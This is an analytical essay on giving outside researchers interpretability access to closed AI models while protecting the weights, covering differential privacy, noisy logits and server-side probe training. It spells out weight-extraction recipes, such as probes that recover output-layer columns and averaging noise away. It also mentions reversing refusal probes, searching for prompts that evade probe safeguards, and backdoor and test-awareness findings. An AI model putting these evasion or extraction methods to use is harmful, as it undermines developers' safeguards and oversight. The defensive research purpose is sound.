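Circuit tracing is harder to do with only summary statistics. It replaces parts of the model with an approximation built from features, then graphs which features influenced which on a single prompt. Different prompts involve different features, so averaging 100 graphs would hide most of these influences. Researchers could use the method only if the developer released graphs for individual prompts.

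Hunting for unexpected behaviour has no fixed output. A researcher reads transcripts, notices something strange, looks at the activations behind it and decides what to do next. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. No team in the game received summary statistics, so the results don't show how well such a team would have done.

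### What researchers say they need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 used models built by the researchers or their employer, 9 used open models and 2 used a mixture. None relied on an API alone. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full access to the code.

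Others disagreed about whether a restricted service could work. One thought that researchers could map where a model handles a fact "without actually knowing exactly what the numbers are", as a patching map does. Another objected that any such service would reveal the architecture, including the number and sizes of the model's components. That objection is fair for the patching map, which has one row per layer. A developer could merge the map's 80 rows into ten, which would hide the number of layers but give the researcher a much coarser map.

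Bucknall and Trager recommended less than the interviewees wanted. Their core features for a research API were information about the model, logits, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They left out access to activations, partly because interpretability methods were then too immature for the largest models. Tools can now read activations from models with hundreds of billions of weights, so that reason no longer holds.

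But more access doesn't help every audit. Goyal and colleagues also tested two tasks on small classifiers. The first was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing models. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only predictions did no better than chance, but access to hidden layers helped a lot. An aggregate-only rule could ruin this second audit, even though its result is a single score, because the suspected developer would calculate that score. The auditor would need proof, for example from an enclave, of which code produced it.

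### Summaries only answer questions somebody asked

The researcher who wanted "everything" had a good reason, because people often don't know what to measure until they have looked at individual cases. Suppose the deception probe is right about 94% of the 2,000 statements. The 120 statements it gets wrong might all contain the word "not", which would suggest that the probe is partly tracking wording. A researcher who sees only the overall accuracy would miss this unless they already suspected it and requested the accuracy on statements containing "not".

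With full access and the most data, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where the model gave a different answer under pressure from the one it would normally give, two of the detectors did no better than guessing. Summary statistics were enough to reveal this weakness, but only because somebody had already collected and labelled the other kinds of lies. The scores also don't show why the detectors failed. Goyal and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up traces of the instruction to lie, but testing this would require examining the activations.

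A simple improvement is to return a right-or-wrong mark for each statement. This breaks the aggregate-only rule, but 2,000 marks take up only 250 bytes, far less than a patching map, which the rule permits. The researcher wrote the statements, so the marks expose no one's personal data. A developer mainly concerned about its weights should probably allow the marks and count the bits released, rather than allow only averages.

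Marks still don't help with behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The usual reply is that researchers can explore on an open model, where they can look at anything, and use the closed model only to confirm what they found. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) offers some support for this, citing work showing that similar algorithms recur in models of different sizes, although the components that carry them out vary. But it also notes that most circuit studies use models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, and the reference model has 125 times as many.

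In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well findings transfer from open to closed models, using eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about passages. Chlenski and colleagues then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the odds of "yes" changed, to find which sentences the answer depended on. Models often agreed on the answer for different reasons. For a typical pairing of an open and a closed model, the open model's answers explained 67% of the variation in the closed model's answers, but the effects of deleting sentences in the open model explained only 40% of the variation in those effects in the closed model. For the worst pair, the second figure was 3%.

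Attention patterns, which show which parts of the text a model weights most, were even more misleading. Their typical agreement across the open models was 90%, but they explained less than 1% of the variation in which sentences mattered. A researcher could find an attention pattern in Llama, confirm that the closed model has it too, and still know almost nothing about why either model answers as it does. It is safer to confirm a finding by changing a model's internals, through patching or ablation, than by checking that two models look alike.

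Usama and Chang's results suggest that findings about later layers are especially risky to transfer from one model to another. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. Similarity between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process a problem similarly but produce the answer differently.

Before querying a closed model, researchers can test whether a finding from one family of open models holds in another. In Chlenski and colleagues' experiment, open models agreed with each other about which sentences mattered almost exactly as much as they agreed with closed models (both around 40%). A finding that doesn't transfer from Llama to Qwen therefore probably won't transfer to a closed model either.

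Researchers can't rehearse an analysis on an open model that doesn't show the behaviour. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees raised this problem for abilities that only the largest models had. GPT-4, for example, could easily keep track of what x and y stood for in a conversation, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in studying that ability in them. Unspoken awareness of being tested may pose the same problem now. If a prediction fails on the closed model, the researcher can't tell from a single low number whether the mechanism is different or just sits in another layer. Requesting the effect at all 80 layers would partly answer that question.

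Data centres allow exceptions for unusual requests. Under the more flexible approach in the KonsortSWD slides, a researcher can obtain a table that falls below the usual minimum by showing that it is safe. A developer could similarly release the activations behind a few strange replies after someone has reviewed the request. But checking final results can take up to 20 working days at the Honest Broker Service. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, so an exception that took 20 working days would arrive after the evaluation was over.

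## What does adding noise to activations or gradients protect?

Rounding an average makes it harder to work out what a single prompt contributed, but it provides no guarantee. With differential privacy, the developer adds enough random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about that prompt. Researchers developed the method to protect individual records in a dataset, such as one patient's medical history. A closed model's main secret is its weights, so the guarantee may not cover what the developer most wants to hide.

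### The definition

Let D be a dataset, such as 10,000 confidential prompts, and let D′ be the same dataset with one record replaced. Two such datasets are neighbours. Let M be a procedure that calculates a result from a dataset and adds noise to it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

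Pr stands for probability. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can become when one record changes. At ε = 0.5, the limit is a factor of exp(ε), or about 1.65. Someone who starts out thinking that either of two prompts is equally likely to be in the dataset can then be at most about 62% sure which one it is after seeing the result. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare results that break this limit. At δ = 0.00001, such results have a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000.

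The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the exact result. Write f(D) for that result, a list of numbers. Its sensitivity is

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the maximum covers all pairs of neighbours.

An activation vector could have any length, so a single unusual prompt could move an average a long way. To prevent this, the server clips the vectors, shrinking any that are longer than a chosen limit C to length C without changing their direction. Replacing one prompt can then move an average of n vectors by at most 2C/n, which happens when the old and new vectors both have length C and point in opposite directions.

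The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent random number to each entry of the result. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Stronger privacy means a smaller ε or δ and therefore more noise. The server has to do the clipping and add the noise itself, because a researcher's script could skip either step.

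### How much noise a mean activation needs

Suppose a company lends a researcher 10,000 confidential customer messages, and the researcher wants their average activation at layer 40 of the reference model, which is a vector of 10,000 numbers. The server clips each activation to a maximum length of 1, so the average also has length at most 1, and replacing one message moves it by at most 0.0002. This maximum change is the sensitivity. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 9.69 times the sensitivity, or about 0.0019.

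Noise of that size on each of 10,000 entries makes a vector about 0.19 long (0.0019 × √10,000), compared with a signal of at most 1. An average over fewer messages needs more noise, because each message then has more influence:

| Messages averaged | Noise per entry | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 0.0097 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.19 |

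Noise that completely hides the activation for a single message can still leave the average over 10,000 messages usable. At this level of privacy, the aggregate-only rule's minimum of 100 inputs is far too low for a whole vector. Even with 2,000 inputs, the number of statements in the deception probe, the noise is about as long as the longest possible signal.

The developer can reduce the noise a little without weakening privacy. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that the usual formula adds more noise than necessary and gives a way to calculate the exact minimum. In this example the minimum is about 7.03 times the sensitivity, which shortens the noise vector for 10,000 messages to 0.14. The usual formula is also proven only for ε below 1 and fails if ε is large enough, so a developer that chooses a large ε should use the exact calculation.

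Small differences between averages are harder to preserve. Suppose 5,000 of the messages are deceptive and 5,000 honest, and the researcher wants the vector from one average to the other. By the usual formula, the noise in that vector has a length of 0.39. If the true difference has a length of 0.1, the noise is almost four times as long. The noisy vector's cosine similarity to the true difference is still about 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for a random vector and 1 for a perfect match. That might be enough for a rough steering experiment, but probably not for identifying which features make up the difference.

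Protecting a single number takes much less noise than protecting a vector. If the probe is already fixed, replacing one of its 2,000 test statements changes its accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. The noise then has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 94% might be reported as 93.6%. Noise of this size would also make the third decimal place nearly random, destroying most of the information a dishonest script could hide there.

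### What is the protected record?

The definition doesn't specify what a record is. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) distinguishes protection for a single example from protection for everything one user contributed. If a user wrote 1,000 of the emails in a dataset, a guarantee that covers one email protects them much less than one that covers all 1,000.

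In the customer messages example, the record is a prompt. This makes sense when the prompts belong to someone other than the researcher, such as a hospital or another evaluator. But in most interpretability experiments, the researcher wrote the prompts or took them from a public dataset, so noise that hides them from the researcher serves no purpose.

The record could also be a document in the model's training data. The noise in the example doesn't guarantee protection for such a document. Removing it before training might slightly change every weight, and therefore the activations on every prompt. Averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce a change that affects all of them. The developer would need either to work out how much one document can change the released average, which is very hard for a large model, or to add noise during training.

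*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the standard method for training with noise. At each step, the developer clips the gradient for each training example and adds noise before updating the weights. The resulting differential privacy guarantee holds even against someone who has the weights. It also covers any activations or gradients calculated from them, because further calculation can't weaken it. Researchers could study such a model on public prompts without adding more noise.

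*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this is too much protection for a language model whose users see only its outputs. This objection is weaker when researchers can read activations and gradients, since they see much more than an ordinary user does. But the loss of accuracy can be severe. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) reports results for RoBERTa, a small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible labels on which guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

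| Training | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Standard noisy training | 46.2% | 54.7% | 63.8% |
| The paper's improved method | 53.9% | 67.2% | 73.4% |

A small ε may also provide less protection than it appears to. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails. Noisy training reduced how much of the text an attacker could extract, but the gains were limited at small values of ε. A developer also can't add this protection to a model it has already trained.

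### Why the weights don't fit the definition

NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as measuring the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Its guarantee compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one individual's data. Model weights have no obvious equivalent of a neighbouring dataset, because they are a single object that the developer wants to hide as a whole.

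One option is to treat any two possible sets of weights as neighbours, so that the result must look almost the same whether it comes from the real model or from one with random weights. A probe's accuracy can differ between two models by up to 100 percentage points, so the noise for ε = 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 969 points. The researcher might receive an accuracy of −700%. This noise would protect the weights, but only by making the result uninformative about the model.

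Another option is to call two models neighbours if they differ in a single weight. This hides one weight out of a trillion, but a thief wants nearly all of them and can use approximate values. The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of weights that differ. If the models differ in 100 weights, the factor of exp(0.5) becomes exp(50), which is no limit in practice.

Noise does still limit how much information an answer can contain about anything, including the weights. The limit comes from Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel and not from differential privacy. If an answer consists of *d* numbers, forms a vector of length at most 1 and has noise of standard deviation σ on each entry, it can carry at most

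(d/2) log₂(1 + 1/(dσ²)) bits.

With noise, a vector averaged over 10,000 messages can carry at most about 24,000 bits (3 kB) of information, while the same vector without noise takes up 20 kB. Copying the whole reference model would therefore take at least 330 million answers instead of 50 million. This limit holds for any attack, but a developer could get a similar reduction by rounding each number to two or three bits instead of adding noise.

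For the activation on a single message, the limit falls to about 0.002 bits. Noise at that level protects the developer's weights very well, but the researcher also learns almost nothing from the activation.

### Noise against extraction

Noise can still make extraction harder, even when it doesn't guarantee that the weights are protected. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2024 that enough noise on the logits would have stopped their attack, though it might also have made the models less useful. Earlier work had tried adding noise only to the answers that attackers need most.

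Many attacks on simple classifiers work by finding the boundary where the answer switches from yes to no. In 2019, Huadi Zheng and colleagues proposed boundary differential privacy, in which the server randomly flips answers only for inputs close to that boundary. The guarantee limits how well anyone can tell which side of the boundary these inputs are on, but it doesn't rule out copying the classifier. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes the tests, which used small models and two tabular datasets. Near the boundary, the server flipped almost half of the answers. But attackers who sent many queries could still reach an extraction rate close to 90%, according to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020).

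Noise added in the wrong place may protect nothing. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) found that noise on the training data didn't hinder extraction, because it hid details of the data but left the classifier's boundaries almost unchanged. Enough noise on the explanations of the classifier's answers could stop extraction, but it harmed the explanations' usefulness more than the attack.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the scores that a model returns to suspicious accounts. The provider chooses how much accuracy these accounts should lose, and the method calculates how much noise to add. For the language models tested, the result was typically within about 2% of the target. A model trained on the noisy scores generally inherited the accuracy loss.

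Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who repeats the same input and averages the answers needs at least 100 queries to reduce the variance of the noise by a factor of 100. But this limit applies to recovering the scores for one input. An attacker who trains a copy of the model can combine information from many different inputs, and Wang and colleagues say that finding the minimum number of queries this takes remains an open problem.

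Their method would also suit outside research poorly, because a researcher whose strange inputs trigger the detector would receive worse data and might publish a false result. A developer that adds noise to the answers a researcher receives should at least tell the researcher how much.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* shows that the structure of the noise can matter more than the amount. The paper tested noise against the attack that finds a model's width from its logits. Multiplying each logit vector by a random number between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's output but did not stop the attack. The toy model from earlier shows why. Its logits are (a, b, 2a + b), and multiplying all three by 5 still leaves the last equal to twice the first plus the second. Adding the same secret vector to every answer also fails, because an attacker can remove it by subtracting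 one answer from another.

Independent noise on each logit worked better, but attackers could average it away by repeating each prompt about 40 times. The defence therefore generates the noise from a secret key and the model's final activations, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. This still worked beyond 50 repeats. The best version, which also reshapes the logits first, withstood every attack tested while keeping output quality high. It has no differential privacy guarantee, so a better attack could still defeat it.

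Repeating a prompt no longer helps honest researchers either. They can still average over different prompts, because each gets different noise. The mean effect of a patch over 1,000 prompts might be accurate even if the effect measured on each prompt is not. An attacker can also try to average out the noise by using almost identical prompts.

### Can attackers and probes read through the noise?

In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The user wants to hide the prompt from the server. In research access, the developer usually wants to hide information about the model from the researcher, but experiments on split inference still show how much noise can be added to activations before they stop being useful.

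Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tried to reconstruct prompts from noisy activations after the fifth layer. GPT-4o rated the model's answers from 0 to 4. These are the results on general questions for two small models:

| Variance of the noise | Qwen3-0.6B: correct tokens | Qwen3-0.6B: answer quality | Falcon3-1B: correct tokens | Falcon3-1B: answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
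| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

"Correct tokens" is the share of reconstructed tokens that were right. For Qwen, noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruined the answers. For Falcon, the noise ruined the answers, but the attacker still recovered most of the prompt. Fan and colleagues got better results by zeroing carefully chosen entries of the activations. On Qwen, this reduced the share of correct tokens to 37%, with an answer quality of 2.92. They don't give an ε for the noise, so the results can't be compared directly with the worked example. Their attacker also had the model's weights, which an outside researcher wouldn't have.

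A low reconstruction score doesn't always mean the text is safe. *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "who has seen my snorkel?", which was reconstructed from noisy data as "whokel scene has mynorkel?". The standard score was low, but a person could easily guess what the question was about.

In *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method much closer to interpretability research. They calculated steering vectors from private examples of good and bad answers, clipped each example's contribution to length 1 and added Gaussian noise. Each example counted as one record. With 1,000 examples, ε was 0.4 for each layer and 2.0 in total for the five layers they steered. With 290 examples, the total ε was 6.6.

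In multiple-choice tests, private steering did about as well as ordinary steering. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-2 7B scored at most 1.2 points lower with private steering than with ordinary steering. This is surprising because, for a model of that width, the noise vector is longer than the steering vector it is added to (about 1.3, compared with at most 1). The noise probably lowers scores so little because it spreads over thousands of directions, most of which hardly affect the behaviour being tested.

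The results are less encouraging for open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated out of 10. For sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, ordinary steering raised the score by 0.12 and private steering raised it by 0.02. For survival instinct, ordinary steering raised it by 0.38 and private steering lowered it by 0.20. Goel and colleagues describe the quality as similar, but the scores are close partly because ordinary steering had little effect. A researcher using private steering to measure that effect would have lost most of it in several cases.

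The noise protected the examples. Goel and colleagues planted a made-up fact among them and tried to detect it from the steered model's answers. On Llama-2, they missed it 1.8% of the time without noise and 19% with noise. On Qwen-2.5, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 50%.

Probes can read some properties through noise meant to hide them. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, reanalysed their start-up's experiments, in which part of a model trains on the user's device and part on a server. In a test of seven defences that added noise to activations or rounded them coarsely, probes could still estimate how much of the text was punctuation. The estimates' correlation with the true amount was 0.79 to 0.89 above the baseline, and the limit for a successful defence was 0.02. The probes still worked when activations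 were rounded to one or two bits, which hurt the model too much to be useful.

Adding noise to gradients worked better, but against a narrower leak. The user's device mixed fake rows of data with real ones, but the fake rows had gradients of exactly zero, so the server could identify them every time. After the gradients were clipped and noise was added, the server could do no better than guess which rows were fake, and the model's prediction loss rose by only about 0.01. Politis and Pappas didn't test stronger attacks that try to reconstruct the text from the noisy gradients.

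Noise cannot hide a property from attackers while leaving it equally readable to researchers if both receive the same answer. When a probe can still find a broad property, such as the amount of punctuation, despite the noise, that helps researchers but is a failure for a developer that wants to hide the property.

### Task accuracy is a poor substitute

Most of the other recent experiments measured only the model's task performance. *SpliTEE* (2026) adds differentially private noise to the data that an enclave sends to a faster GPU. Without the noise, an attacker could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy. The paper reports that the privacy parameter ε can be set so that the noise doesn't affect the model's accuracy. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) also measures performance on ordinary language tasks. Neither paper tests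 probes or activation patching.

A model can keep its performance while its internals become much harder to study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 small with scrambled token identities. It performed about as well as before, but the patterns in its attention heads changed dramatically, and patching results no longer matched those from the ordinary model. The experiment used a small model and tested scrambling rather than added noise, but it suggests that an unchanged benchmark score isn't enough to show that a privacy measure leaves interpretability research intact.

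Two other experiments give a rough idea of what different methods can tolerate, though neither used privacy noise. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined the tiny differences that arise when the same model runs with different inference settings, such as how many inputs it processes at once. These differences never changed a probe's accuracy on activations from prompts by more than 0.47 percentage points. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) mixed the results of patching and similar methods with randomly shuffled copies, then gave them to AI systems trying to work out what parts of a model do. The systems' conclusions became less accurate as the results became more corrupted.

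None of these experiments measured how patching results change as ε gets smaller. Before offering access to a closed model, a developer could test this on an open one by repeating a known patching experiment at several values of ε to see when the layer that matters stops standing out from the noise. That value of ε will depend heavily on the number of prompts. A patching effect measured on 100 pairs of prompts, with each pair's effect clipped to between −1 and 1, needs noise of about 0.19 at ε = 0.5, even if the researcher asks for only one layer and position. An effect of 0.8 would still be easy to see, but an effect of 0.1 would not.

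## Can probes and sparse dictionaries be trained without exporting activations?

A developer can train a researcher's probes and sparse dictionaries on its own servers instead of exporting raw or noised activations. For a probe, this removes most of the exposure, because the researcher receives a single vector rather than a million activations. Releasing a sparse dictionary still discloses a lot of data, because it contains a separate direction for every feature.

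### Training on the server

For the deception probe, the researcher would send the 2,000 labelled statements and a training recipe specifying the layer, the token position, the type of probe and the settings for fitting it. The server would then fit the probe, test it on held-out statements, delete the activations and return either the coefficients or just the accuracy.

NNsight can already run training without exporting activations on the open models that NDIF hosts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give two example scripts, one that trains a linear map inside Llama 3.1 405B and one that trains a small add-on for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the second script, the server creates the add-on's parameters and sends them to the researcher's computer when training ends. The researcher submits the whole training loop as a single request, so activations never have to pass between the two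 machines between steps. But the second script also prints part of the add-on after every step, and the developer of a closed model would have to treat those printouts as results too.

### How large is the trained object?

In the reference model, a probe has 10,000 coefficients, one for each entry of an activation vector, plus a constant. If the server trains the probe on 1 million activations, it reads 20 GB of data and exports 20 kB, the size of one raw activation. The probe stays that size however many examples it is trained on.

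A sparse autoencoder is much larger. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a collection of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training rewards an accurate x̂ and penalises the number of nonzero features.

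With 1 million features, W₁ and W₂ each contain 10 billion numbers, so the dictionary takes up about 40 GB. Training it on 500 million activations uses 10 TB of data, 250 times the dictionary's size. Even so, the dictionary is as large as 2 million raw activations, or 4% of the model. Using more data wouldn't change its size. Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-feature dictionaries on 16 billion tokens. For the reference model, that would mean 320 TB of activations, and the dictionary would still be 40 GB.

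Each of these dictionaries also covers only one layer. A set for all 80 layers would take up 3.2 TB, more than three times the size of the model. A dictionary also depends on the training text and its random starting values, so not all of this is information about the weights. But a developer that promised never to release its weights would probably be uneasy about releasing a set this large.

Some types of dictionary copy part of the model's computation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders, which learn to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input. Transcoders for every layer would together approximate the feed-forward parts, which hold most of the reference model's weights. A rival would still lack the attention parts, and it isn't clear how good a copy it could build. Developers should still treat an exported transcoder as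 a partial copy of a layer.

### Recipes that extract weights

A dishonest researcher can use training in place to read a model's weights. Suppose the researcher submits a recipe for a linear probe that predicts the logit for "Paris" from the final activation vector. Since *z* = *hW*, that logit is *h* multiplied by one column of *W*, and the best probe is that column. The server would return 10,000 of the model's weights from an ordinary-looking training run, and 100,000 such runs would return all of *W*. Training on more activations would make the copy more accurate.

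The example script for Llama 3.1 405B does something similar for an innocent purpose. Its "probe" predicts the whole output of one layer from the output of the layer before, so it is a linear approximation of that layer. For the reference model, such a probe would contain 100 million numbers and take up 200 MB, compared with 20 kB for an ordinary probe.

The developer should therefore accept only labels that the researcher supplies, and limit each probe to one output or a few. A researcher could abuse even yes-or-no labels by labeling each prompt according to whether the model preferred "Paris" or "Rome" as the next word, then training a probe on the final activations. The probe's direction would approximate the difference between two columns of *W*. For probes on the last layer, the simplest remedy is to return only their accuracies.

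Very small training sets are a problem too. In 2024, Anthropic built probes from generic pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The probes detected when models with a deliberately planted backdoor were about to misbehave, with AUROC scores above 0.99, so researchers may not need much data. But if a probe is the difference between two average activations, a probe trained on one pair is the raw difference between two activations. The aggregate-only rule's minimum of 100 inputs is therefore worth keeping for probe training.

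### Streaming or storing

The server can either stream activations, training on each batch and then deleting it, or store them all on disk for reuse. Streaming is safer because a 10 TB archive of activations gives an intruder one more thing to steal.

For research, storing activations is usually better than regenerating them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They stored about 22 petabytes, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2. The disks also have to be fast, since training one dictionary on the 9-billion-weight Gemma model required reading more than a gigabyte per second.

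Lieberum and colleagues say streaming makes more sense when the researcher knows the exact settings in advance. A developer could make streaming more flexible by feeding the same stream to several training runs with different settings, then deleting each batch once every run has used it.

### Who pays for the computing?

The best public figures for a model as large as the reference model come from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in about six hours.

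At that speed, one machine could process the deception probe's 2,000 statements in about three seconds, if each has 20 tokens. A million such statements would take 24 minutes. Probes are cheap enough that a developer could run them without charging researchers, and the staff time spent reviewing the request would cost far more.

Collecting 500 million activations for a dictionary would take one machine about ten hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $240, not including training the dictionary. Collecting activations for 16 billion tokens would cost about $7,600. The cost rises quickly when researchers want many layers and settings. Gemma Scope, for example, used more than 20% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3.

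The developer could train one dictionary for a model and let all approved researchers use it on the server, which would be less wasteful than each group paying for its own. The developer would choose the training text, which might contain few examples of the behaviour a group wants to study, so researchers should be able to request a new dictionary trained on their own texts.

### Choosing settings and finding bugs

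Researchers rarely know the best layer for a probe in advance, but they lose almost nothing by searching for it remotely. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) fits a probe at every layer and divides the examples into five parts to test each probe on examples it wasn't trained on. For the reference model, this would mean 400 fits, five at each of 80 layers. The server would need to hold 3.2 GB of activations for the 2,000 statements, but it would return only the 80 average accuracies, which take up about 100 bytes.

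For a dictionary, the main choice is how strongly to penalise active features. Lieberum and colleagues compare dictionaries by the average number of active features and by how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Both figures would pass the aggregate-only rule. But the team notes that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of dictionary quality, so someone choosing between two dictionaries will often want to read examples as well.

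Debugging is harder without exporting activations. NNsight's checks with fake data can catch a vector of the wrong length but not a label attached to the wrong activation. This could easily happen on a fast server. As Goodfire explains, such servers merge text from unrelated requests into one batch and cut long prompts into chunks, so the software has to keep track of which activation belongs to which token. If it mixes them up, the probe's accuracy might be 50%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

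One solution is to train a second probe on something easy, such as the language of the text. If that fails too, the software is probably broken. The researcher can also shuffle the labels, which should bring accuracy down to chance. If it stays well above chance, some of the test statements have probably leaked into the training set.

### What to release from a dictionary

The developer can release the whole dictionary, the descriptions of its features, the features active on a given text, or only accuracy figures. The sizes below assume 1 million features, descriptions of about 50 characters, and 100 active features per token.

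| Release | Size | What a researcher can check | What a rival could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 40 GB | Which features have similar directions; much more if activations are also available | Learn the model's width and study how it organises concepts |
| Feature labels only | 50 MB | Whether the dictionary is supposed to contain a concept, but not whether the label is right | See which concepts the model distinguishes |
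| Feature activations on request | 450 bytes per token | Whether a label fits new texts, and what is active when the model lies | Use them as extra training data for distillation |
| Accuracy figures | About 10 bits each | Whether the features predict a property better than the text alone | Almost nothing |

The full dictionary is the largest release, but a researcher can't run it on any text without activations from the model, because its encoder takes them as input.

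The dictionary becomes much more revealing when combined with feature activations, because its decoder can turn the 450 bytes for one token back into an approximate activation vector, which would take up 20 kB in raw form. A limit on outgoing data strict enough for raw activations would then let through about 44 times as many approximate ones. A developer that offers feature activations should therefore keep the dictionary on its own servers. Researchers could still test labels on texts of their choice, which is most of what they need a dictionary for.

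Goodfire published full dictionaries for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and its Ember service gave users access to such tools over the internet. For an earlier Llama dictionary, it invited safety researchers to request the unmoderated version. Because these models' weights were already public, Goodfire only had to worry about misuse. A closed developer must also protect its weights, so a hosted service like Ember would suit it better than a download.

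### Can a probe also steer the model?

A probe's direction often works as a steering vector, because researchers can calculate both as the difference between the means of two sets of activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses this method for probes that distinguish testing from deployment, and Goel and colleagues use it for their steering vectors.

A probe fitted by logistic regression may need converting if the activations were rescaled before fitting. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* subtracts the mean of each activation entry and divides by its standard deviation. After fitting, it divides each coefficient by the same standard deviation to get a direction that applies to the original activations.

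Even then, a good probe may be a poor steering vector. Suppose that deception adds 1 to the first entry of a two-entry activation, and that random variation shifts both entries equally. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the variation, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along that direction would also lower the second entry, whereas deception changes the activation by only (1, 0).

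A researcher can use a probe's direction to steer the model only if they can also write to its activations. That access is risky because they could, for example, upload a refusal probe with its signs reversed to suppress refusals. The developer should therefore control which vectors researchers can add and how strongly, even if it already exports probes. It could also let researchers select approved vectors by name, as under the aggregate-only rule.

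This would help with one of the requests in Apollo Research's paper on white-box access, which is to let outside evaluators suppress a model's internal vectors related to test awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The developer could give evaluators a switch that suppresses the vectors, without releasing the vectors themselves.

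In 2025, Anthropic tested linear probes as a way to detect harmful content with little compute. Probes used as safeguards need more care than others, because someone with the probe and the model's gradients could search for harmful prompts that score low. It would be safer to let outside researchers measure how often the probe fails without giving them its coefficients.

### Training a probe with noise

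If the labelled prompts are confidential, the developer can train the probe with DP-SGD, the method for training with noise described earlier. The server adds noise only to the gradients on the probe's 10,000 coefficients and leaves the model's weights alone. For a logistic probe, the gradient from example i is

gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation, yᵢ is the label (0 or 1) and pᵢ is the probe's current estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The server clips every gᵢ to a maximum length C and adds the noise to their average.

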